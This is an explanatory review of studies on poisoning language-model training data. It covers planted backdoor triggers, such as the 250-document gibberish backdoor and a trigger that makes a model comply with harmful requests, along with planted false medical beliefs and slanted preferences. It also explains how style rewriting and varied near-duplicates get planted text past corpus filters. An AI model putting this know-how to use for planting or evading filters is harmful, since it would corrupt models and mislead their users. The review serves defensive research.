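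The first kind of junk did more harm. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the harder ARC questions, with step-by-step reasoning, fell from 72.1% to 57.2% as the share of this junk rose from 0% to 100%. The model's score for finding and using information in long texts fell from 89.7 to 71.0, and it complied with more harmful requests. With the second kind, reasoning accuracy fell from 76.6% to 67.7%, but replacing a fifth of the junk with better posts prevented the drop.

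This experiment measured general ability and safety, not recall of facts. Most of the wrong answers came from skipped reasoning, perhaps because the training posts were very short. But popularity alone also lowered reasoning scores, so length was not the whole explanation. After training on ten times as many instructions, the best repaired model still scored 17.3 percentage points below the original on the harder ARC questions. However, the damage came from training a finished model on about 1.2 million tokens of only tweets, which is very different from having some junk in a large, mixed corpus.

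### Text written by AI

AI-written text raises a different concern, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called model collapse in 2024. They showed that when each generation of a model trains on the previous one's output, rare content disappears and the output gets worse. Xing and colleagues cite this as a risk for pretraining, since the web now contains so much AI-written text. In the main reply, published the same year as Shumailov's work, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original human text and added each generation's output to it, and the error stayed within a limit. The web is closer to the second case, because old pages mostly remain available when new ones appear. Both groups measured how well models capture the original data, not whether the models' statements are true.

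### When the false answer is more probable

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, address false answers that come from true but lopsided text. In their example, a corpus mentions the red shoes of brand A 1,000 times as often as the blue shoes of brand B, so the model may learn that shoes are red and get brand B wrong. They found traces of the right answers in such cases. On PopQA, a set of questions mostly about little-known people and things, Qwen3-8B ranked the right answer first for only 16% of questions, but among its 50 most likely answers for 37%.

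Their method, PretrainRL, first collects the wrong answers that a model tends to give to each type of question. It then continues pretraining with pairs of true and false answers, and makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(\text{true})}{p_0(\text{true})} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(\text{false})}{p_0(\text{false})}\right) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

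Here $p_0$ is the original model's probability for an answer, $p_\theta$ is the new model's, $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are fixed weights. The first term shrinks when the true answer becomes more likely relative to the false one, which can happen if the model makes the false answer less likely without making the true one more likely. The second term, the ordinary prediction error on the true statement, is included to discourage this. With the first term alone, accuracy on PopQA fell.

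With both terms, accuracy rose from 13.1% to 37.7% for Qwen3-4B, from 16.3% to 48.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 19.4% to 63.4% for Qwen3-14B and from 23.7% to 50.2% for Llama3-8B. Ordinary further training on the true statements raised accuracy less for the two smaller Qwen models, to 30.0% and 38.5%.

These figures measure factual accuracy, but the training facts and the test both came from PopQA, so the figures show how well the method stores facts it is given. General ability changed less. Qwen3-4B's MMLU score barely changed, but its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8% to 66.1%. The method also needs a list of correct answers, so it cannot fix an error that nobody has noticed.

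## Training experiments with planted false documents

People who publish false text for language models to learn may want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. They may also want to plant a false belief, such as a false claim about a drug, which could affect any answer on the subject. Researchers use "belief" loosely here to mean the answer a model is most likely to give. Backdoors are easier to measure, and the best-known experiment tested one.

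### The 250-document study

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reported what was then the largest experiment on planted training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The training corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with more text for larger models. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, in which random text followed a trigger phrase.

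The planted backdoor made the model produce gibberish rather than state a false belief. The model wrote normally until the trigger appeared in the prompt, then produced strings of unrelated words. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted the backdoor as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 planted documents and worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

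Earlier experiments had fixed the planted share of the text instead, for example at 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the same length for the 13-billion-parameter model. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, roughly what Anthropic lists for Claude Opus 5, the number would be about 6 million, so the largest models would be protected by the size of their training data. If the number of documents needed stays the same as the corpus grows, size gives no protection, and a larger crawl of the web offers more places to plant them. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the extra clean text by learning from fewer examples.

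The same pattern appeared in two smaller tests. One continued the training of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The other fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of planted examples the backdoor needed.

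However, 10 trillion tokens is nearly 40 times the largest corpus in the study. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for behaviours more complex than producing gibberish.

The finding that a fixed number of planted documents is enough, however large the corpus, may not hold for false beliefs. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so it is always followed by gibberish, whatever the corpus size. A false claim usually has to compete with true ones. If 250 pages falsely report that lead levels in Harrow Falls fell by 40%, hardly any other pages will contradict them, because few mention the town. But the same number of pages giving the wrong year for the end of the First World War would compete with a huge number of correct ones, and that number grows with the corpus. This suggests that the number of planted pages would matter most for obscure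 subjects, and their share of the corpus for well-known ones, though the reasoning is based on how pretraining works, not on an experiment.

The share also matters for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. Its perplexity rose, relative to that of a clean model, by about

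$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained.

### Medical misinformation

Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University published the best-known experiment with planted medical falsehoods in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile, a public training corpus, contained more than 14 million references to these topics. The team had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles and used them to replace 0.5% or 1% of the text on one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered copies produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about other medical subjects.

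The team then lowered the share of misinformation in the training data. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the main result, that replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this share. But a model trained on clean text also makes mistakes, so the 4.8% increase is a better measure of the planted articles' effect.

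The altered models scored about as well on five standard medical benchmarks as models trained on the original corpus, so the benchmarks did not reveal the problem. This may be because a benchmark that covers all of medicine has few questions on the planted articles' subject.

Alber and colleagues also built a screen for the models' output. It finds the medical terms in an answer and checks the statements about them against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of validated relations between drugs, diseases and the like. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' own medical centre, the screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content from the altered models. That figure is the screen's sensitivity, so it does not reflect how often the screen flags correct statements by mistake. The screen works with any model, but it might flag a new finding as an error if the graph lacks it.

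The team estimated that the same attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. This assumes that the planted share of the training data has to stay at 0.001%. If the number of planted articles matters rather than their share, as it did for the gibberish backdoor, far fewer might be enough.

### Planted preferences

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) offers some evidence on whether the number of planted texts or their share of the training data matters for a model's opinions. The researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch and planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean training, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 52.5% of test pairs, which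 is close to chance. This rose to 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of tokens, and to 71.2% at 0.01%.

At the lowest share of planted text, the effect grew with model size, from 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. But the larger models were trained on more text overall, and so on more planted text. Among models trained on similar amounts of planted text, size mattered much less. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points, and about 280,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, even though the planted share of the larger model's training text was only a tenth as large. The effect therefore seems to depend more on the amount of planted text than on its share, at least for questions on which a clean model has no clear preference.

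### Overwriting facts that a model already has

Developers sometimes continue pretraining an existing model on newer text, from which it can also learn falsehoods. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) did this to four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using text about 52 simple facts. Some documents stated the fact correctly, while others contained a plausible error, such as naming Marseille as the capital of France. The false documents made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the text.

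When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer to 5–9% of questions. This rose to 27–33% when half the text was false, and to over 55% when at least 90% was, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which does not match its results.) Typically, between a quarter and a third of answers were ambiguous. Among the clear answers, the proportion of false ones was therefore fairly close to the proportion of false text, much as a simple count of 70 wrong pages and 30 right ones would suggest.

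The models tended to switch from true to false answers suddenly, after a long stretch with little change. When the researchers asked for reasons, models early in this training made up facts to fit the error, for example that helium has four protons. After longer training, the models still gave the false answer, but their explanations broke down into repetition. The models also gave fewer correct answers to questions in Russian, though there they gave unclear answers more often than the planted one.

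As with the medical models, a standard test could miss the damage. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, stayed largely stable, although scores on the commonsense test HellaSwag dropped sharply. The experiment is an extreme case because the new text was only about the 52 facts. In a developer's update, false statements would make up a far smaller share of the text.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly a larger model holds a planted belief, to find out whether developers could use such training to control what a model believes. For each of 24 false facts, they separately fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chat model, on 40,000 AI-written documents about that fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

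Most of the planted beliefs usually survived both a warning from the researchers that the model's training had included something false and a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. The model also used the beliefs in related tasks. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and the tests for it included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.

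Beliefs held up better when they were more plausible. False claims about recent events held up well, but claims that contradicted basic science did not. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### Correct answers, wrong decisions

Researchers usually test for a planted falsehood by asking the model about it directly. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) checked whether the model's direct answer predicts its decisions that depend on the same fact. They further trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each false capital. For comparison, they trained the same models on matching true statements.

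The models then played a guessing game with eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. A simple program asked each model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was among four of the cards, and then picked the card that best fitted the answers. The program always used the same rule, so its pick could change only if the model's answers changed.

In direct comparisons, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, the program picked it on only 2.7% to 21.3% of boards, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after true training. The false statements also caused other mistakes. With Gemma 2 9B, the program picked correctly 88.1% of the time after true training and 61.7% after false training, and picks of the false capital account for less than half of the difference. If some of the model's answers fit the true capital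 and others fit the false one, together they can point to a third city.

False training could also damage a model's use of a fact that it still got right when asked directly. In a test with 500 statements per capital, two small Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet these cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training had changed the smaller model's pick from the correct one to the false capital, and for 12 of 18 such boards for the larger model.

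Tian and Rizoiu then tried to correct the model by training it on true statements. In the version of the experiment where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected model preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, however, its answers led to the right card on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. A model that had seen only true statements before the same extra training reached the right card on 88.4%. The corrected model hardly ever pointed to the old false capital, but its yes-or-no answers had become almost random.

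This result comes from three runs of one model, and it depended on how the falsehoods entered the training data. When the false statements appeared alongside the true ones in training, the corrected model still led to the right card on 82.7% of boards.

The second half of the study used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, the police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training on the posts, a Qwen3.5 model reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers to general questions about the fires. It did so in 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts, and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

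Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so searching for that false number would have missed most of the false stories. To see which part of the posts caused the false stories, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. When the posts gave the correct number, 24, but used the misleading phrase "arrests for arson", 58.3% of answers still falsely reported arrests. No answers did so when the posts gave the wrong number with accurate wording, although the model often repeated that number.

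When asked how many people the police had charged over deliberate fires, the model gave the false number, 183, in 22 of 48 replies early in training and in 3 of 48 at the end. However, the numbers it gave instead were often also too high, such as 133. Decisions that depended on whether the number was above 50 or 100 therefore got slightly worse, from 78 wrong out of 96 to 86. The planted posts were only part of the cause of these wrong decisions, since 68 of 96 were also wrong after neutral training.

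### How much text, and how long the effect lasts

| Study | When the text was added | Planted text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger |
| Alber and colleagues | Pretraining | About 2,000 articles, 0.001% of tokens | 4.8% increase in harmful content |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | Preference for one company |
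| Churina and colleagues | Continued pretraining | Half of the text | False answers to 27–33% of questions |
| Slocum and colleagues | Fine-tuning of a chat model | 40,000 documents per fact | Firm belief in plausible falsehoods |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Continued training | 1,000 statements per fact | False capital preferred in at least 95.8% of comparisons |

Most of these are just the amounts the researchers used, and smaller amounts might also have worked. Only the gibberish study narrowed the minimum to between 100 and 250 documents. In all these training runs, the researchers added the planted text directly to the training data, so it did not have to pass a developer's filters.

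Later training sometimes weakens planted content. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text, the backdoor that made it switch to German gradually became less reliable. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

The evidence is mixed on whether instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples to follow requests, removes planted opinions and beliefs. It did not repair the medical models of Alber and colleagues. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, it removed most of the planted preference, and it removed more in larger models. When planted text made up 0.1% of tokens, the smallest model kept 7.4 of the 18.6 percentage points it had gained, and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0.

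*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, where a harmful backdoor survived clean post-training and was stronger in larger models. The results may differ because the studies planted different things. Ordinary chat training can shift a preference that shows up in answers to ordinary questions, but it may leave a backdoor unchanged if it never includes the trigger. Neither study tested models larger than the 2025 models, and there seems to be no published replication of the 250-document result above 13 billion parameters.

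Mixing in more clean data does not reliably prevent backdoors either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a prompt mentioned the name Michael. These examples alone had no effect. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples without the name, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. They attribute this to the contrast with the clean examples, which let the model connect the behaviour with the name instead of with the task.

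Whether further training suppresses a false fact seems to depend more on what the new text is about than on how much of it there is. Tian and Rizoiu took one set of models that had learned false capitals for certain countries and trained them for 2,048 more updates on text that did not mention those countries. The number of answers that gave a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements about the same countries suppressed the false answers.

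## Why filters miss deliberate falsehoods

On the open web, a false page has to get past a developer's filters before a model can learn from it. Graf and colleagues point out that developers design these filters to remove low-quality pages and text that isn't natural language, so a deliberate falsehood can get through if it is well written.

Filters may miss deliberate falsehoods for several reasons. The truth of a sentence depends on the world, not on its wording, and a deliberate falsehood can imitate the style of good text. Judging a claim by its source is also imperfect, since reliable outlets sometimes err and poor ones are often right. False claims also move to new sites and get reworded, and the people who write them can adapt to the filter. It is hard to dispute that truth depends on the world, but the evidence for the other points is uneven.

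### Truth and wording

"Lead fell by 40%" and "lead fell by 11%" differ only in a number. A program needs outside information to tell which is right, and that information can be wrong. At the end of 2017, the best record for Harrow Falls was the health department's report, which put the drop at 18%.

The argument is weaker for claims that many sources have already settled. A model trained on many pages that name Paris as the capital of France can flag a page that names Berlin. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) tested whether a Llama model could identify headlines that contained misinformation. From its training alone, the model caught 53% of 5,000 false headlines and wrongly flagged 31% of 2,000 true ones. With retrieved evidence in the prompt, it caught 99.8% and wrongly flagged 15%. Outside information therefore helps a great deal, but only if someone has published evidence about the claim, and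 nobody may ever have checked a pipe company's figure for one town.

A text can also mislead without containing a wrong figure. In the bushfire posts, for example, Tian and Rizoiu combined the correct number with the words "arrests for arson". A program that compared the number with police records would have passed those posts.

### The style of good text

Quality classifiers give higher scores to Wikipedia-style text, so rewriting a rejected page in that style can get it accepted. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages, and about 5% to 7% of them, depending on the classifier, passed only after the rewriting. Part of the problem is the scores used to train such classifiers. On 100 pages whose scores had changed a lot, human raters gave scores 0.77 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the Llama model used in place of the one that produced the training scores.

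Most poor pages still failed the filter after the rewriting, so changing a page's style does not always get it through. But these were ordinary pages that nobody had written to pass a filter.

Fake-news detectors also depend on style. In 2024 Jiaying Wu and colleagues rewrote fake articles in the neutral tone of a credible outlet, which lowered the F1 scores of detectors trained for the task by up to 38%. F1 combines how many fakes a detector catches with how many of its alarms are right. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested three general chat models without such training: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They judged 59% to 89% of the original articles correctly, depending on the model and the collection. In the hardest test, which presented fake news in the style of a reputable paper and real news in the style of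 a tabloid, accuracy fell to between 31% and 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The models still assigned high confidence to their wrong answers.

However, in the same study, having GPT-3.5 rewrite all the articles, real and fake, in an objective or neutral tone did little harm. The models' confidence matched their accuracy about as well as before, and on one collection accuracy rose slightly. Sensational and emotional rewrites caused most of the decline in performance. Singh and colleagues suggest that these made every article look fake. If so, true stories in a lurid style may be the bigger problem for such models, though the study did not count errors on real and fake articles separately. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards.

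Studies disagree on whether AI-written falsehoods are harder to detect than human-written ones. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) cites research in which misinformation from language models was often harder to detect. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which detectors flagged AI-written fake news more readily, but also flagged real news that a model had paraphrased. Those detectors were probably responding to signs of AI writing, which are weak evidence that a story is false.

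There is a mathematical limit on what any filter can achieve from style alone. Suppose that a share $g_1(z)$ of the planted documents and a share $g_0(z)$ of all other documents have style $z$. If the filter removes a share $s$ of the planted documents and wrongly removes a share $f$ of the others, then

$$s - f \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_z |g_1(z) - g_0(z)|.$$

The right-hand side is 1 if the two groups have no style in common. It is 0 if they have the same mix of styles, in which case the filter removes the same share of each group.

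Graf and colleagues tested something close to the second case. They replaced readers' comments on stored copies of web pages with short planted texts, then ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, a public training corpus. Of the pages whose comments were still there after text extraction, 5.5% passed every filter. The rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that had passed both.

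The filters removed 94.5% of the planted pages, but they also removed 92.8% of such pages when they still had their original comments. The difference, $s - f$, was only 1.7 percentage points, so the filters hardly distinguished planted text from ordinary comments.

### Reliable sites, unreliable sites and moving targets

If the text offers few clues to its reliability, a developer can judge the website instead. The best-known ratings of news sites come from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, NewsGuard scores sites on nine criteria, such as whether they correct their errors, and researchers treat sites that score below 60 out of 100 as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check uses a 10-point scale on which higher scores are worse. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) found in *High level of correspondence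 across different news domain quality rating sets* that different sets of ratings largely agree.

Agreement between raters makes a list more credible as a judgement of sites, but the developer needs to judge individual claims. *False memories to fake news* (2026) criticises studies that count a post as misinformation whenever it links to a listed site. This method misses falsehoods from anywhere else and treats everything on a listed site as false.

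Reputable outlets can do more harm than notorious ones because they have more readers. In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how Facebook content had affected people's willingness to take a Covid vaccine. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, vaccine-sceptical content that fact-checkers had not flagged had 46 times the effect of flagged misinformation. MIT Sloan (2024) explains that the unflagged content was less persuasive but reached far more people, and that misleading content from mainstream news, such as an accurate story about a healthy young person who died after a vaccination, mattered more than fake news. The study concerns human readers, so it does not show how such stories would affect a model.

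A site's reliability also varies by subject. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) trained a classifier to predict how reliable a source is from the way editors use it. Wikipedia's list of sources rates the Huffington Post as fairly reliable on non-political topics, but for articles about Covid the classifier gave it only a 7% chance of being reliable. The classifier also made plain mistakes, such as giving YouTube a 64% chance of being reliable on climate change.

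Lists of misinformation sites also go out of date. *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (2024) sampled suspected misinformation sites and found that 8% were dead, 4% redirected to newer addresses and 2% had switched to content other than news. The paper also describes an automatic search for new misinformation sites that uses the links between sites. Of 111 news sites the search proposed, 20 had high or very high reliability.

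Blocking the site where a false story began does not remove the copies on other sites. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) followed stories across news sites and found that both reliable and unreliable outlets often pick up stories from some of them, including the Daily Mail's. If a developer blocked the pipe company's website, the pages that had copied its 40% figure would still be in the corpus.

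Comments and forum posts are similarly hard to filter because the planted text appears on someone else's site. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. They expect planted text to have more influence in languages with less text online, but did not test this.

Some developers have a model rewrite web pages into cleaner training text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, about two thirds of the planted false or slanted claims survived this step, because a faithful rewrite keeps a page's claims. Rewriting did remove less natural kinds of planted material, such as strings meant to make a model produce nonsense.

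### Authors who adapt

A spam filter can rely on habits that spammers have not yet changed. Someone who plants text on purpose can change it once it stops working. Many filters are public, which lets other researchers examine them, but Graf and colleagues note that it also lets an attacker revise planted text to get past them. They did not measure how much this would help the attacker.

Some filters look for unusual documents instead of known signs of planting. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several on a set of maths exercises containing 5,040 ordinary examples and 100 planted to make a model reveal private data. Most versions found none of the planted examples, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect. False claims could be harder or easier to find than these examples, but there is no reason to expect them to be unusual.

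### A billion documents, 250 of them planted

Even a very good filter has trouble with something this rare. Take a corpus of a billion documents, of which 250 are planted, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. Suppose that a filter catches 99% of planted documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It removes about 248 planted documents and about a million good ones. If $\pi$ is the planted share of the corpus, the chance that a flagged document is planted is

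$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f},$$

which here is about 1 in 4,000.

People could not realistically sort the million flagged documents by hand. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) estimates that the world's more than 400 fact-checking organisations together produce about 110,000 checks a year. At that rate, checking each document once would take about nine years.

Measured error rates are worse than those in the example. In *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), GPT-4.1 screened notes that an assistant had stored from social media comments. It flagged 82.1% of 7,000 notes from deliberately biased comments, but only 63.0% of those about politics, and wrongly flagged 5.6% of 1,000 neutral ones. At the overall rates, a filter on the example's billion documents would remove 56 million good documents and leave about 45 of the 250 planted ones. This is only a rough guide, because bias is not the same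 as falsehood.

There is a good reply to this pessimism. A million documents is only 0.1% of the corpus, which a developer can easily spare, and the filter leaves just two or three planted documents. An attacker who wants 250 to survive a 99% filter has to plant

$$\frac{250}{1 - 0.99} = 25{,}000$$

of them. So the filter multiplies the attacker's work by 100 even though nearly all its alarms are false. At the GPT-4.1 rate, the attacker would need only about 1,400.

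This calculation assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently. But near-identical documents get nearly identical scores, so if all 250 are versions of one text, the filter is likely to catch all of them or none. In that case, a 99% catch rate leaves a 1% chance that all 250 survive, whereas with independent catches the chance would be practically zero. If the attacker plants ten different texts in 250 versions each, only 2,500 documents in total, the chance that at least one set survives is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. An attacker who can test texts against the filter beforehand can choose one that passes.

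Duplicate removal counters this strategy by deleting exact copies, which forces the attacker to vary the text. But rewritten versions can get past duplicate detection while staying similar enough to get the same score from a classifier. The cost of 25,000 therefore applies to an attacker whose documents truly differ from one another, and is probably an overestimate for any other attacker.

### How the kinds of filter compare

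The tests of these filters used different material, so their results show rough strengths and weaknesses, not a ranking.

| Filter | Planted, false or biased text removed | Good text removed |
|---|---|---|
| Domain list | Not measured | Every true page on a listed site |
| Rules, language and quality filters (Graf and colleagues) | 94.5% of pages with planted comments | 92.8% of the same kind of page |
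| Duplicate removal (Graf and colleagues) | No effect | Not measured |
| Fact-checking by a Llama model (*Toward a Safer Web*) | 53% of false headlines | 31% of true headlines |
| The same with retrieved evidence | 99.8% | 15% |
| Bias check by GPT-4.1 (*MEMORY Wins All*) | 82.1% | 5.6% |
| Medical knowledge graph (Alber and colleagues) | 91.9% of harmful answers | Not part of this figure |
| Curated or licensed text only | Not measured | Most of the web |

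Duplicate removal probably had no effect in the test by Graf and colleagues because it compared whole pages. The planted comments were only a small part of each page, and the rest of the content differed from page to page.

Fact-checking with evidence has the highest catch rate, but wrongly flagging 15% of true text would remove about 150 million of the billion documents. It would also require a search for each claim, and the evidence would often come from the same web that the developer is trying to clean. A knowledge graph avoids that problem because experts have already checked its contents, but it covers only its own field. And the medical screen checked a model's answers, which are far fewer than the documents in a training corpus.

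Using only curated or licensed text would keep out most of what strangers post online, but it would also leave much less training data, since Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3. Curated sources also contain errors, like the health department's 18%. They can be tampered with too: Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that outsiders could plant text in training data through Wikipedia.

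### Why removing a topic works

Filtering can work when unwanted documents are recognisable from their text alone. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) sought to train models with little knowledge of the biology relevant to weapons. They first searched the corpus for technical terms, and about 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few to need a closer look. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then reviewed the rest. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

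The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on what was left, did about as well as chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge, with no measurable loss in its general abilities. The knowledge was also hard to restore to the filtered models, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject.

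A document about viruses has to use the vocabulary of virology, whether or not its claims are true. A false claim about lead pipes needs no special vocabulary, so no quick search would narrow down the corpus. Removing harmless documents by mistake also matters less when the filter targets a topic. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much because they could accept losing some harmless biology. A falsehood filter that was equally strict about lead in Harrow Falls would remove the correct figure of 11% along with the false figure of 40%.

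O'Brien and colleagues instead contrast knowledge with general tendencies. Filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models safer, and they suspect the reason is that a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on precise facts. They think knowledge comes from a small set of documents and that a model cannot learn it without them. A planted claim also depends on a small set of documents, so by this reasoning removing them would work too, if the developer could find them.

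O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents on the subject, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written from real papers. These did not suppress the knowledge any further, and they often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

A developer could use a topic filter against falsehoods by removing everything on a disputed question from the training data, but the model would then learn neither the false figure nor the true one. An assistant built on this model could still look the answer up, since the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. However, the assistant could also retrieve a source that contains the falsehood.

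A program can also recognise where text sits on a page. Graf and colleagues found that online advertisements are an unlikely route into training data, because a standard crawler saves a page before its advertisements load. For comments, they propose removing them or filtering them separately, and flagging pages where new ones appear between two crawls. Nobody would have to decide which comments are true, but useful ones would be removed too.

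### Formal limits on filtering

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some harmful content is undetectable to any practical filter. Its main theorem concerns a filter that screens users' prompts before a model receives them. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed, long computation to solve. An attacker can hide a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, and a model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot even tell that the prompt contains an instruction.

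The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that there are many different harmless prompts among which harmful ones can be hidden, and it uses a model built for the purpose. A second theorem covers filters on a model's output, and holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In that theorem, whether an output is harmful depends on a standard that neither the filter nor the model can access.

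Neither theorem is about training data or false claims. The first assumption has a parallel in data filtering, because a filter for a huge corpus has to use much less compute than the model. The classifiers that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested have only 110 million parameters and can process about a page of text at a time. But a claim like the pipe company's is stated plainly, and a filter with the right facts could flag it as false, so the difficulty is having those facts rather than reading the text.

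Planted preferences may be harder to detect. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that filters given a full description of how a fine-tuning set had been altered flagged less than 6% of the altered examples, about the same rate as in clean data. The same kinds of filter had caught every example of a standard backdoor. The altered data gave GPT-4.1 and other models a liking for a particular person, country or religion, rather than a false belief. It also made up the whole fine-tuning set in most of the tests, a far larger share than 250 documents in a billion.

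### True text that a filter would remove

A filter's mistakes are not random, so they can do more harm than losing a million random documents, which would hardly matter. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports uneven errors in a different kind of filter, detectors of AI-written text, which were set to wrongly flag 1% of human writing on standard test sets. On real web pages, one detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones, and its errors clustered on certain websites. If a falsehood filter behaved the same way, it could remove most of what some communities have written while its average error rate still looked low.

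Human judgements can also introduce a slant. O'Brien and colleagues list cultural bias among the known problems of content filtering. *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources* warns that its automated search depends heavily on the sites it starts from. About 90% of the starting sites had addresses in the United States, as did 80% of the sites the search found.

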